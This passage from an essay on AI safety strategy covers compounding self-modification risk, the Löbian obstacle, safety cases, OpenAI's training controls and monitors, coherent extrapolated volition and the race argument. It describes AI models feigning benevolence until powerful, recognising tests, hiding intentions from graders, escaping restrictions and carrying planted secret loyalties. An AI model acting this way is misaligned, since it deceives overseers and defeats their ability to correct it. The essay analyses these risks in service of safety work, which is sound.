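| 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | 30 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 300 million |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 0.0001% | 3 trillion |

Testing alone can't provide this kind of assurance, because it would take far more trials than there are changes to make. A valid proof can cover every case. The proof could still rest on a false assumption, or the program checking it could have a bug, but that risk wouldn't necessarily grow with every change.

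The 63 per cent figure depends heavily on the assumptions that the changes fail independently and that the risk per change stays constant. If a single hidden fault either spoiled every change or spoiled none, the chance of disaster over the whole series would still be one in a million. The AI might also get better at checking its own work. If the risk per change started at one in a million and halved after every thousand changes, the total risk would be only about 0.2 per cent. The calculation is a good reason to worry about small errors that accumulate, but we can't use it to estimate how likely a disaster is.

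### The Löbian obstacle

An AI that relied on proof would face a difficulty when it came to build its successor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the kind of trust it would need, which is a formal proof that whatever its successors conclude will be true. The difficulty arises as follows:

1. An AI acts only if it can prove from its axioms, the basic assumptions of its mathematics, that the action is safe.
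2. It considers building a more intelligent successor with the same rule and the same axioms.
3. It can prove that the successor will take only actions that the successor has proved safe.
4. To approve the successor, it also has to prove that an action is safe whenever the successor has proved it safe.
5. It generally can't, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem.

By Löb's theorem, a consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if these axioms prove P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. The AI could therefore approve the successor's actions only by proving each one safe in advance. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, means that the AI would have to do the successor's thinking first, and would then have little reason to build a more intelligent successor.

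One repair is to give the AI an extra axiom stating that the original axioms prove only truths. It can then trust a successor that uses the original axioms, but not one that uses the extra axiom as well, so each generation has to give up an axiom. An AI that starts with ten such axioms, each stating that all the axioms below it prove only truths, can have ten generations of descendants before the extra axioms run out. The descendants might be more intelligent in other ways, but their mathematics would get weaker.

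Another proposal is for the programmers to install a fixed proof checker, require a proof of safety for every change, and forbid the AI to alter the checker. This would block some safe changes that the AI couldn't prove safe, which might be acceptable. The obstacle is that the AI still couldn't prove that a successor relying on the checker would be safe, so it would be following a rule it couldn't justify by its own standard of proof. The programmers can impose the rule because they trust ordinary arithmetic without a proof that it is trustworthy, but the AI could then never improve its basic logic.

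Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, looked for a design in which an AI would approve successors much like itself, with similar goals. They called such agents "tiling" because the pattern repeats with each generation. The most straightforward way to formalize these agents runs into a logical problem called the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that technical methods can avoid it, and extended their model to environments the agent only partly knows. Their version for agents that reason with probabilities was very crude, and they left open what basic rule such an agent should use to decide whether to modify itself.

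That was a large gap, because any AI acting in the real world has to deal with uncertainty. Uncertainty also offers a way around Löb's theorem. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. An AI that is 99.9 per cent confident in its successor's conclusions isn't claiming that all of them are true. Armstrong didn't show that such an agent would preserve its goals, but Demski and colleagues sketch some basic results of this kind for idealised agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value.

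But if an AI settles for less than certainty, small risks can accumulate again. Suppose each of a thousand successors has a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping its predecessor's goals, and the chances are independent. The original goals then have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving to the last successor.

### From proof to testing

Even a complete solution to the Löbian obstacle would not have ensured that an AI had the right goal, since a chain of successors can pass on a bad goal as faithfully as a good one. The proof programme also assumed software whose parts had known purposes. Trained models don't have such parts, so it is hard even to state what a proof about their goals would have to show. MIRI later gave up the programme, and Yudkowsky now wants AI development to stop.

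A company that trains a new leading model every few months has only a few successors to check each year, rather than a million separate changes. Each training run adjusts billions of numbers, but the company can test the finished model and correct or discard it.

In an invented example, each new model has a 5 per cent chance of acquiring harmful goals. If nobody checks, the chance that ten models in a row are safe is about 60 per cent. If tests catch nine out of ten harmful models and the company fixes those, the chance rises to about 95 per cent. If the tests catch only half, it is about 78 per cent. Testing can therefore make up for a good deal of uncertainty about training, but only if the tests stay reliable as the models become more capable.

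Tests may not be enough to assure designers that an AI is safe. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an unsafe AI might imitate a benevolent one until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. A model that recognises tests could pass them all without being safe. Adding more tests of the same kind wouldn't help much, since the model could recognise those too.

### OpenAI's safety cases

In other industries, engineers often have to justify a dangerous system with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have to explain why their test results support the claim of safety, not just list them. The argument covers only the stated context, so a case for a model that answers questions wouldn't justify letting the same model run experiments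 with internet access.

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) distinguish four kinds of argument that a developer could use. The last column gives one way each might stop working for a more capable successor.

| Argument | What the developer has to show | What could go wrong with a successor |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The AI couldn't cause a catastrophe if it tried | It gains the missing ability |
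| Control | Outside safeguards would stop it | It finds a way past them |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause a catastrophe but wouldn't | Training gives it different tendencies |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge it safe | It is too advanced for the advisers to assess |

On 29 September 2026, after its agents had escaped their restrictions several times, OpenAI published safety guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines don't cover use of the finished model, whether inside or outside the company.

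OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star", so they were a goal rather than a firm condition for every training run. It acknowledged that AI developers would struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

Several of the recommendations resemble safeguards that Yudkowsky proposed in 2001. OpenAI wants developers to store agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them, which serves some of the purposes of his flight recorder. A live monitor should alert someone on call and automatically pause a run before it does harm, much as his counter would have. Other recommendations deal with problems specific to trained models. Developers should penalise models for cheating on tasks. They should also measure how often models recognise that they are being tested, and stop training if that rate reaches a set level.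 Automated graders shouldn't see a model's written reasoning, because training could then teach the model to hide its intentions.

By Mowshowitz's account, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve a run, and staff would record their objections in advance. He calls the plan a great improvement, but doubts that even carrying it out in full would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries that it relies on listing risks one at a time, since the list may be incomplete. He also wants OpenAI to treat any attempt at harmful behaviour as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it. That would be sensible, because a blocked attempt is evidence that the model is untrustworthy, even though it is also evidence that the controls work.

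OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from one stage to the next. During training it relies mainly on control, because it can't yet fully rely on alignment. It trains its frontier models without live internet access, in several layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Once a model is in use and has more access, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment.

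This moves the check much closer to where Yudkowsky wanted it. A check just before release is too late if the danger comes from a model that its makers are still training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for models at its highest risk level, whether or not the company planned to release them. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI acknowledged that more capable models are also riskier to develop and test internally.

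Safeguards during training don't remove the need for trust. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, AI safety researcher Sam Bowman says he is fairly convinced that current models have no hidden malign intentions. But he can't rule out that something in a particular conversation might make a model act out of character, and one such lapse could give it an opportunity to do damage. He also says that no leading company has all the infrastructure it would need for a strong safety case based on control.

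Rare lapses matter because companies run their models so often. If one conversation in 100 million went badly wrong, a model that held a billion conversations would have about ten such lapses. So the problem of a million small risks adding up also arises within a single model, even if it never changes its own code.

### What one model's tests say about the next

A developer who runs 3,000 varied tests without a failure can be 95 per cent confident that the model fails on fewer than one in 1,000 similar tasks. The result applies to a successor only if the developer has reason to think the successor will behave similarly. That may be a reasonable assumption for small updates, but the tests become weaker evidence the more the successor differs in ability, training or access to tools.

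OpenAI met this problem in 2026, when some of its staff were using a new model built for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and that it failed in ways the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. The earlier tests had worked on previous models partly because those models couldn't keep going long enough to fail in these ways.

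OpenAI could learn from this failure because the damage was limited, which nobody could count on in a hard takeoff. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat more reassuring, because OpenAI discovered in testing, before the public could use the model, that it was worse than its predecessor. But OpenAI could test the model only after training it, and the predecessor's results had not been enough to prevent the regression.

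Earlier tests are still useful. If a training method has kept ten successive models honest as their abilities grew, it deserves more confidence than one tried on a single model. Developers can also learn which warning signs usually appear first, and test partly trained versions so that they can stop early. Such evidence supports a small next step better than a large one. It helps least at the point that worries Yudkowsky most, when an AI first becomes able to deceive its testers or defeat its safeguards, because no earlier model could do either.

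On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed common limits on the steps themselves. Under the plan described in Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. Evidence from below the threshold would therefore probably overstate how well monitoring works above it.

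OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower number is better. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A successor could therefore become much more capable without crossing the perplexity threshold, so OpenAI wants to use other tests as well.

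### Using AI to check AI

If AI speeds up the research that makes models more capable, safety research may have to speed up too. Anthropic's supervision experiment suggested that AI could help. People could trust the agents' score without trusting the agents, because people had written the scoring rules. But the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models, so a high score on the small version of a problem isn't enough for a safety case.

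Many questions about a successor have no such score. If an AI adviser reports that a new model has no hidden goals, people have to examine its evidence or rely on its judgement. Clymer and colleagues call relying on its judgement deference, and it requires a separate argument that the adviser is honest and able to understand the new model. An adviser that shares its training with the new model might also share its faults.

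The adviser, a little like the AI in the Löbian obstacle, has to vouch for a more intelligent system whose thinking it can't fully reproduce. It can give a probability instead of a proof, so Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, but people still need to find out how accurate its probabilities are. They can check its record on models whose faults they already know, perhaps including some they trained to have hidden faults. That record becomes less informative as new models become harder for people to understand.

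OpenAI has said that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement isn't happening today and that developers shouldn't pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely", in a post quoted by Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. By the time anyone claims that this condition has been met, AI may have produced much of the evidence for it.

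## Whose values the system should carry

Even if an AI adviser correctly told a developer that a new model had the goals its makers intended, everyone else would still have to live with those goals. In a hard, local takeoff, the people who wrote the leading system's aims may decide the future for everyone before outsiders can respond. They got the job by being good at programming, which gives them no right to decide how others should live. Yudkowsky concluded that they have a duty to make the outcome depend as little as possible on who they happen to be.

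The duty is weaker if many systems advance together and can restrain one another, but that helps less if the projects hire similar people who make the same mistakes.

### Discounting the programmers' quirks

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky called this aim programmer independence. He divided the human mind into three layers. The bottom layer contains the complex traits nearly all people share. The middle layer contains abilities and strengths of emotion, which vary along a bell curve. The top layer is personality, including the beliefs and ideas a person has picked up. The AI's values should ultimately rest on the two lower layers and take nothing from its programmers' personalities.

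He imagined combining the drives that people share. Selfish drives would mostly cancel out, because each person wants a different person to come first, while a sense of fairness would add up. In his example, a boy wants all of a candy bar and a girl wants to split it evenly. A compromise between their demands would give him three-quarters, but the fair division is still half each. Similarly, if 5 per cent of people each think they should own the whole Solar System, their demands shouldn't shift the result.

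The AI would reach these shared values by learning its programmers' reasons as well as their opinions. Yudkowsky described a planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both factions ultimately want fewer accidents, but they disagree about which side is safer. An AI taught by a programmer who favors the left should adopt the goal of preventing accidents, check the facts, and drive on the right if that turns out to be safer.

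He expected people's reasons to be more alike than their verdicts, because people justify themselves by appealing to things their audience also accepts. Asking "why?" again tends to turn up a more widely shared reason. He predicted that AIs built by two people with different philosophies would be much closer in philosophy than their builders were. Nobody had tested this, and he admitted that some of the shared reasons would be common to a culture rather than to all of humanity. A team drawn from one country or profession could easily mistake its own assumptions for human nature.

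Yudkowsky didn't require perfect agreement, but whatever the method left undecided should matter far less to any one person than the benefits everyone would share. That would rule out an AI that exterminates people to solve a mathematical problem, but people could still disagree bitterly about how to live together afterwards.

### What people would want if they knew more

Three years later, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a more definite aim in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He argued that the first superintelligence should work out what humanity would want under better conditions, and act where those wishes agree. His simplest example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B.

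The AI would extrapolate each person's wishes in four ways:

- **Knowing more.** Fred learns where the diamond is.
- **Thinking faster.** Someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks thinks for another week and finds a simpler way.
- **Being more the people they wish they were.** Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is dangerous. In fact he hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan.
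- **Having grown up further together.** The AI models how people would influence one another, since nobody forms their values alone in a cell.

People's extrapolated wishes cohere when many of them agree strongly and few strongly oppose them. Strength and consistency count as well as numbers, so a weak, self-contradictory preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, consistent one held by 10 per cent. For example, if each person in the larger group counted a tenth as much as each person in the smaller one, the smaller group would win by 10 to 6.

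Yudkowsky also wanted stopping something to be easier than making it happen. If our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, that may be a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but not to make everyone eat them. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should consult a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

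He changed his mind about these rules within two days of writing them. A system that required broad agreement for every change might never replace its programmers' first attempt with something better. He therefore treated the rules as suggestions for a world that people might later choose, not necessarily as part of the initial system. That system had to be good enough to ask humanity what should replace it.

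### What the programmers may and may not do

Yudkowsky thought programmers who gave their own wishes extra weight would be hijacking humanity's future. To test an instruction, he asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were about to build a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a mistake. He wouldn't want them to build their present morality into it, however sure of it they were, and they would object to his for the same reason. Both sides could accept advice to include everyone and to look for errors in their own values, so he tried to follow that advice himself.

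The programmers should also avoid giving people a reason to fight over the first version, though a fair design can remove that reason only for some groups. In an invented example, a faction values a world run on its own principles at 100 and one based on everyone's wishes at 90. If it cooperates with its rivals, there is a 10 per cent chance that a technical error kills everyone, and if it races them the chance is 30 per cent. Cooperation is worth 81 to the faction, while racing is worth at most 70, even if it is certain to win. But someone who wants to own the world might value the shared outcome at only 50. Cooperating would be worth 45 to him, so he would race.

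Yudkowsky would let the programmers stop the extrapolation once it is running, but not steer it. If the first method fails, they may try another plausible way of asking what humanity wants, up to about three attempts in all. With enough attempts, they could keep going until humanity's supposed wishes matched their own. Choosing among three outcomes gives them about 1.6 bits of influence over the future, and choosing among sixteen would give them 4 bits.

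Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The judge might catch a disaster, but might also reject an improvement. He pointed out that most American abolitionists in 1800 would have been disgusted by interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to such marriages.

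### When most people want something terrible

Suppose that, even after extrapolation, 80 per cent of humanity is selfish and 20 per cent cares about fairness. The majority might vote to let people do whatever they like with their own computers, including creating conscious beings and torturing them, because the rule would harm none of the voters. Yudkowsky accepted that his design could produce this outcome.

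The original rules on coherence might prevent it, since the 20 per cent would object strongly while most of the others might be indifferent. But he had stopped treating those rules as a firm part of the starting design. He also feared that the 80 per cent would vote to exclude the minority from later decisions.

Programmers could prevent the torture by writing a bill of rights into the AI, but he rejected this too. An AI can learn only from people which rights are inalienable, and if most extrapolated people don't recognise a right, the programmers would be imposing it on them. He guessed that if he wrote down ten rights, at least three would be wrong. He hoped humanity would add its own bill of rights when it replaced the first version.

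Another option is to let each person's extrapolated wishes govern only that person's life. Yudkowsky objected that people could move from a collective system to an individual one but not back, so any mistake in the rules between individuals would be permanent. A strictly individual system might also turn a baby into something other than an adult, because the AI would extrapolate only the baby's mind, and a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult.

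Yudkowsky argued that using the off switch would leave humanity no worse off than before, but this isn't true if a less careful project is about to finish.

His refusal to write any rights into the design isn't neutral either. His starting design counts the people alive at the time and lets them decide whether chimpanzees, for example, should ever have a vote. The beings whom the 80 per cent might torture don't exist yet, so their wishes aren't counted. He admitted that leaving the decision to humanity is itself a decision. Since programmers have to choose some starting point, a ban on torture that people could later lift seems safer than no ban. But every programmer will have a favourite exception that seems just as obvious to them.

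### Hibbard's objections

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard doubted that humanity's extrapolated wishes would converge. (SIAI is the Singularity Institute.) Any prediction covers a range of possible futures, and people might want different things in each. Yudkowsky's design allows for this by acting only where the possible futures agree. He thought it might be enough to predict with 99 per cent confidence that 78 to 82 per cent of people would support some emergency measure. Hibbard also objected to the idea of a "final" state of the human future, but Yudkowsky had already written in a June 2004 mailing-list message that the collective volition might change its own procedure, or choose to write something other than a Friendly AI.

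Hibbard raised a harder objection. He argued that before the AI was intelligent enough to extrapolate anything, it would need values to guide its learning, probably through reinforcement, and that the theory didn't supply any. Yudkowsky could answer that he was describing the aim and not the method, and that his earlier book had proposed interim goals for programmers to correct. Hibbard's point still matters for trained models, because training with rewards shapes a model's behaviour long before it could work out what humanity would want. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* later presented Yudkowsky's proposal as something to try only if you are extremely confident that you can align an AI with complicated aims.

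Hibbard wanted an AI to learn to recognise human happiness, combine everyone's happiness by some formula and give great weight to the future. Yudkowsky had warned that an AI trained to make people smile might fill the Solar System with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence could surely tell people from drawings. It could, but that ability wouldn't stop it from pursuing the wrong goal if its training had rewarded the wrong thing. Training an AI towards Yudkowsky's aim of extrapolating people's wishes could fail in the same way, so this objection doesn't show that his aim is safer than Hibbard's.

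Hibbard also thought that Gödel's incompleteness theorem threatened the plan to prove that the AI's values would never change. According to the theorem, any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove some truths. This doesn't rule out proving a particular fact about an AI, but later work on the Löbian obstacle showed that a closely related result does cause trouble when an AI tries to trust its successors.

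His most serious objection is political, and he had already used it in 2003 to argue for regulation. The proposal could help only if a project using it finished first, and he found it hard to imagine the Singularity Institute beating Google, IBM, Microsoft or the US Department of Defense. Even if it did, he expected the US government to take over the project and threaten to imprison staff who continued or publicised their work. He said this had happened to George Davida, a Wisconsin professor who tried to patent an encryption device in 1977. If humanity's wishes didn't converge and the AI shut itself down, someone else could still build a different one.

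*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contains no good answer to this. A design that favours nobody gives governments less reason to seize it, but only if they understand the design and believe the programmers have followed it. Hibbard was also right that large, well-funded organisations would lead the field.

### Secrecy and the right to be asked

Yudkowsky recommended telling only one adviser about a takeoff, but he thought the project might be able to continue in full view if the public had become used to the idea. He also assumed that nobody else in the field, himself included, was significantly more competent than the adviser, and he claimed no special right to know.

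There is a reasonable case for secrecy. If a takeoff lasts hours, the public has no time to debate it, and an announcement might attract soldiers or thieves. But people who face a serious risk are normally owed a chance to object before someone else imposes it on them. Even a surgeon who is sure that a conscious patient would agree to an operation has to ask first.

Coherent extrapolated volition counts everyone's wishes without asking anyone, and Yudkowsky saw the danger of this in ordinary life. He wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement should stand, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky thought a sufficiently capable AI could be an exception because it could extrapolate far more reliably than people can. But people have to decide whether to start the AI, and until there is evidence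 that it works, programmers who launch it in secret are in much the same position as the politician.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed a common good principle, which holds that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. The principle rules out an AI that serves only its owners, but it doesn't by itself require anyone's consent. A secret project could sincerely aim to benefit everyone and still give them no say. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell such a project from one that only claimed good intentions.

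The public therefore has to have its say mostly before a takeoff begins. Developers can publish what aims they intend to give the AI, who can change those aims, and what would make the developers stop, without publishing the code. Yudkowsky did some of this. He wrote in 2004 that describing his current plans was one of his responsibilities, even though he feared readers would waste their time arguing about politics.

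### Writing aims for a trained model

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. Yudkowsky scorned plans to give an AI "Four Great Moral Principles", partly because the AI would ignore everything the list left out. That objection is weaker for a model trained on a vast amount of human writing, because such a model can fill many gaps in a short document. His other complaint, that the people who wrote such lists made no provision for being wrong, still applies.

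Publishing an AI's aims lets outsiders argue with them, but vague wording can hide what those aims mean in practice. In an earlier *SIAI critique*, Hibbard warned that wealthy organisations would define vague terms to suit themselves, and so build AIs that served narrow interests. For example, a company that tells its model to avoid "harm" still has to decide whether harm includes damage to the company.

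To support programmer independence, the people who write these documents should give the reason behind each rule, so that the AI can correct the rule if the reason turns out to be wrong. Where they feel sure that something is wrong but can't fully explain why, they should say so, which Yudkowsky called setting an anchor. The AI can then look for the missing reason instead of dropping the rule when one argument for it fails. They also shouldn't exaggerate their confidence. If they claim to be 99 per cent sure of 100 statements and only 95 turn out to be true, the AI will learn to discount what they tell it.

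A writer can apply the al-Qaeda test to an individual rule by asking whether the same instruction would be acceptable from a rival company or a hostile government. An instruction to present both sides of an election fairly would probably pass, but one to favour the developer's own country would fail.

None of this deals with people who deliberately cheat. An AI has a secret loyalty if it covertly serves a particular person or group while appearing to serve its users or the public. Someone with access to the training data might create such a loyalty by adding examples, and it would not appear in the published document. The model could follow the document perfectly except on the few occasions when the loyalty mattered. If one request in a million triggered the hidden behaviour, 10,000 randomly chosen tests would have about a 1 per cent chance of including one.

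In Yudkowsky's 2001 design, an AI that caught its programmers lying about something basic to its goals might have to reject nearly everything they had taught it. This protects against dishonest programmers only if the AI looks for the lie, and someone who plants a secret loyalty could also train the AI not to look. An AI that accepts correction is also vulnerable, because it might accept corrections from the wrong people.

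The protection therefore has to come largely from how people organise the work. No individual or small group should be able to change a model's aims or training data alone, and even the chief executive should be unable to edit the record of changes. Outside testers should check specifically whether the model favours the company's owners, staff or government. Yudkowsky's distinction between steering and stopping also applies here. A company can safely let many people halt a training run, but it should make sure that no small group of them can secretly redirect it.

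## Whether to build, regulate or hold back

A company can guard its own training runs well and still be overtaken by one that doesn't. People who take that danger seriously disagree about what a responsible builder should do. In 2001 Yudkowsky wanted to finish a safe system before anyone finished an unsafe one. Hibbard wanted governments to control every builder. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wanted nobody to build the most dangerous technologies. By 2023 Yudkowsky was calling for a worldwide halt, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work, though neither stopped altogether.

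### Joy's case for giving the technology up

In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in *Wired* in April 2000, Joy called for relinquishment, a decision not to develop the most dangerous technologies and to limit the search for the knowledge behind them. He was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included machines more intelligent than people. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, so governments have some control over who makes them. Joy feared that small groups could misuse the newer technologies with little more than knowledge, and that the products might copy themselves and spread.

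Joy's precedent was the United States' decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. This precedent is only partly encouraging, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty that followed and then secretly ran a large weapons programme for years. Joy worried that small groups could build dangerous technology with ordinary equipment, but if they can, governments will also struggle to enforce a ban on it.

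### The 2001 case against stopping

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky objected to Joy's repeated claim that "we" must relinquish these technologies. He replied that humanity isn't united enough for there to be such a "we", and that if it were, it could more easily end world hunger. At most, he argued, the United States and most other countries might ban AI while computers kept getting cheaper. AI would then come within reach of countries outside the ban, later of small factions, and eventually of a lone hacker in a basement. He suggested that anyone who hoped to halt progress in computing should first get every country to give up nuclear weapons, as a test case.

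He accepted that a ban can work when the aim is only to keep a technology rare. Public hostility might confine human cloning to a few secret and expensive projects, which would change little elsewhere. A ban on seed AI, however, would fail if even one project succeeded.

Yudkowsky also thought that delay favoured careless builders. As computing power grows, less brilliant people can build AI, but making it Friendly doesn't obviously get easier. He therefore wanted someone to build Friendly AI soon after AI first became possible, while only very able researchers could build any AI.

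A failed attempt at a ban could be worse than no attempt. It would drive projects into secrecy, stop researchers sharing ideas about safety, and give the lead to whoever ignored the ban. Yudkowsky thought people underestimate this danger because they can't bear to accept any risk of extinction. They may reject a plan with a 20 per cent risk in favour of one with a 5 per cent chance of no risk and a 95 per cent chance of a 90 per cent risk, which is an overall risk of 85.5 per cent.

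### The 2001 case against regulation

Yudkowsky objected to regulation because he doubted regulators' competence. He expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to solve the safety problem. He thought a committee would enforce whatever sounded plausible to its members. Nearly everyone he had heard discuss compulsory safeguards wanted something "unbreakable" or "nonremovable", as if the AI were a prisoner. He feared that lawmakers with this attitude would treat an AI's ability to correct its own goals as a loophole and forbid it.

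He conceded that a review board could do some good without understanding safety better than the best researchers, as long as at least one leading project was less competent than the board. But the board would also impose its ideas on all the projects that were more competent than it was.

Yudkowsky also doubted that a court could check what mattered. An inspector can see whether a self-copying machine encrypts its blueprint, but can't easily see whether programmers have been honest with themselves about the reasons they teach an AI. He compared this to a law requiring programmers to write code in separate, self-contained parts. Someone who didn't understand the idea would write code that only looked that way. He preferred informal pressure from people who could judge a project as a whole.

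This objection sets too high a standard for law. Yudkowsky wanted a rule that a court could check and that would also guarantee a Friendly AI, but car safety laws don't guarantee a safe journey. A law that requires a test, a report or a waiting period can be useful even if some of the danger remains.

### Selective support

Yudkowsky recommended choosing the technology you want to come first and speeding it up, rather than banning or regulating. He chose Friendly AI because it could help people control nanotechnology, whereas safe nanotechnology would do less to make AI safe. Supporters could also start without first winning enough political power to pass a law.

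The strategy depended on safety taking little extra work. Yudkowsky predicted that even a rushed project would spend no more than a tenth as many hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI, so a careless rival would gain little by skipping it. The exception was a world with so much computing power that people could evolve an AI by brute force instead of designing it. Safety would then take up most of the programmers' effort, and any project that skipped it would win. He thought humanity might survive ten leading projects under those conditions, but not a hundred.

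Training a neural network isn't the same as evolving one, but it resembles this exception more than the careful design he had in mind.

A few companies with enormous data centres, rather than lone hackers, build the most capable systems, so a government that wanted to regulate or stop them would know where to look. This advantage may not last, because better algorithms let smaller groups later reach the same level with fewer computers.

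### Hibbard's case for public control

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) objected that Yudkowsky was trusting the good intentions of individuals, which history shows to be dangerous. He expected superintelligence to change who holds power, and he expected the people already in power to use the technology to protect their position.

Even well-meaning researchers couldn't prevent this, because they wouldn't own the machines. Individual scientists might have the crucial ideas, but wealthy organisations would read them in public journals, buy them or hire the scientists. The most powerful AIs would then run on five-billion-dollar computers rather than five-thousand-dollar ones. Corporations would train their AIs to seek profit, and governments would train theirs to seek political and military power.

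Hibbard therefore wanted a public movement strong enough to make governments regulate AI, and an agency to monitor development and enforce the rules. He compared these rules to existing ones on dangerous cars, household chemicals and pollution. When the Singularity Institute asked what an enforceable regulation would look like, he drafted one. He also accused its members of contempt for the democratic process, which reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s.

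Today the intentions of the brightest researchers matter less than what their employers decide to train and release. But Hibbard's remedy relies on governments, which he also expected to misuse AI for power. An agency might restrain companies and leave the army's own project alone. His answer was public pressure, which works slowly. Goertzel, who took part in the argument, suggested that much of the disagreement came from different expectations about how fast AI would develop. If a takeoff lasts decades, a political movement can influence it along the way, but if it lasts days, the movement can only prepare beforehand.

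### The race argument

Yudkowsky's strategy of 2001 relied on an argument that still appears in defences of AI companies:

1. Others will build dangerous AI whatever we do.
2. They will be less careful than we are.
3. If we get there first, we can make the outcome safer.

Amodei's version, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is more qualified. He says his "Race to the Top" means that a company can show that careful practices are possible and put pressure on its competitors to copy them, not that it should rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For example, he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. But he also says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that a leading company has more influence over the others.

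**Others may eventually build it anyway, but not necessarily soon.** ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't draw so heavily on American models, published methods and stolen secrets. If American companies held back each new model for six months, their Chinese competitors would have six months' less progress to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

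Restricting American companies' computing power would shrink their lead, but perhaps by less than it seems. If each large step in ability takes ten times as much computing as the last, a company that gave up half its computers would lose only about 0.3 of a step. These are rough estimates, and Chinese companies could catch up faster if they obtained more chips. Still, they suggest that the leaders partly cause the progress they call inevitable. Amodei accepts part of this when he says that being ahead also accelerates the field.

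Developers often can't know whether their competitors will be less careful than they are. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Developers can't all be the most careful, though each can call its competitors careless. The fear of authoritarian states is partly a different worry, since a dictatorship might build AI very carefully and then use it to oppress people.

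Being first makes the outcome safer only if the leader uses its lead to work on safety. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that a controlled ascent has to be short compared with the project's lead, or a careless project will overtake it. A company with a three-month lead would lose it by taking a year for safety work.

Joining the race may also make everyone hurry. In an invented example, a careful company working at its own pace would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and its careless rival a 30 per cent chance. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 30 per cent. If it joins, both companies hurry, and their risks rise to 20 and 40 per cent. If each is equally likely to finish first, the overall risk is still 30 per cent, and the AI arrives sooner. The risk would fall to 20 per cent only if the careful company were certain to win.

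Mowshowitz similarly argues that Anthropic's effort to stay at the front encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He doubts that the extra influence from leading is worth the extra speed, since Amodei admits that a company in second place can still set an example.

### Why the most optimistic group acts first

The race argument is more dangerous when several groups each decide for themselves. Suppose starting a seed AI would be a disaster, and each group able to start one studies the question honestly but has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. Only one group has to start one for the disaster to happen.

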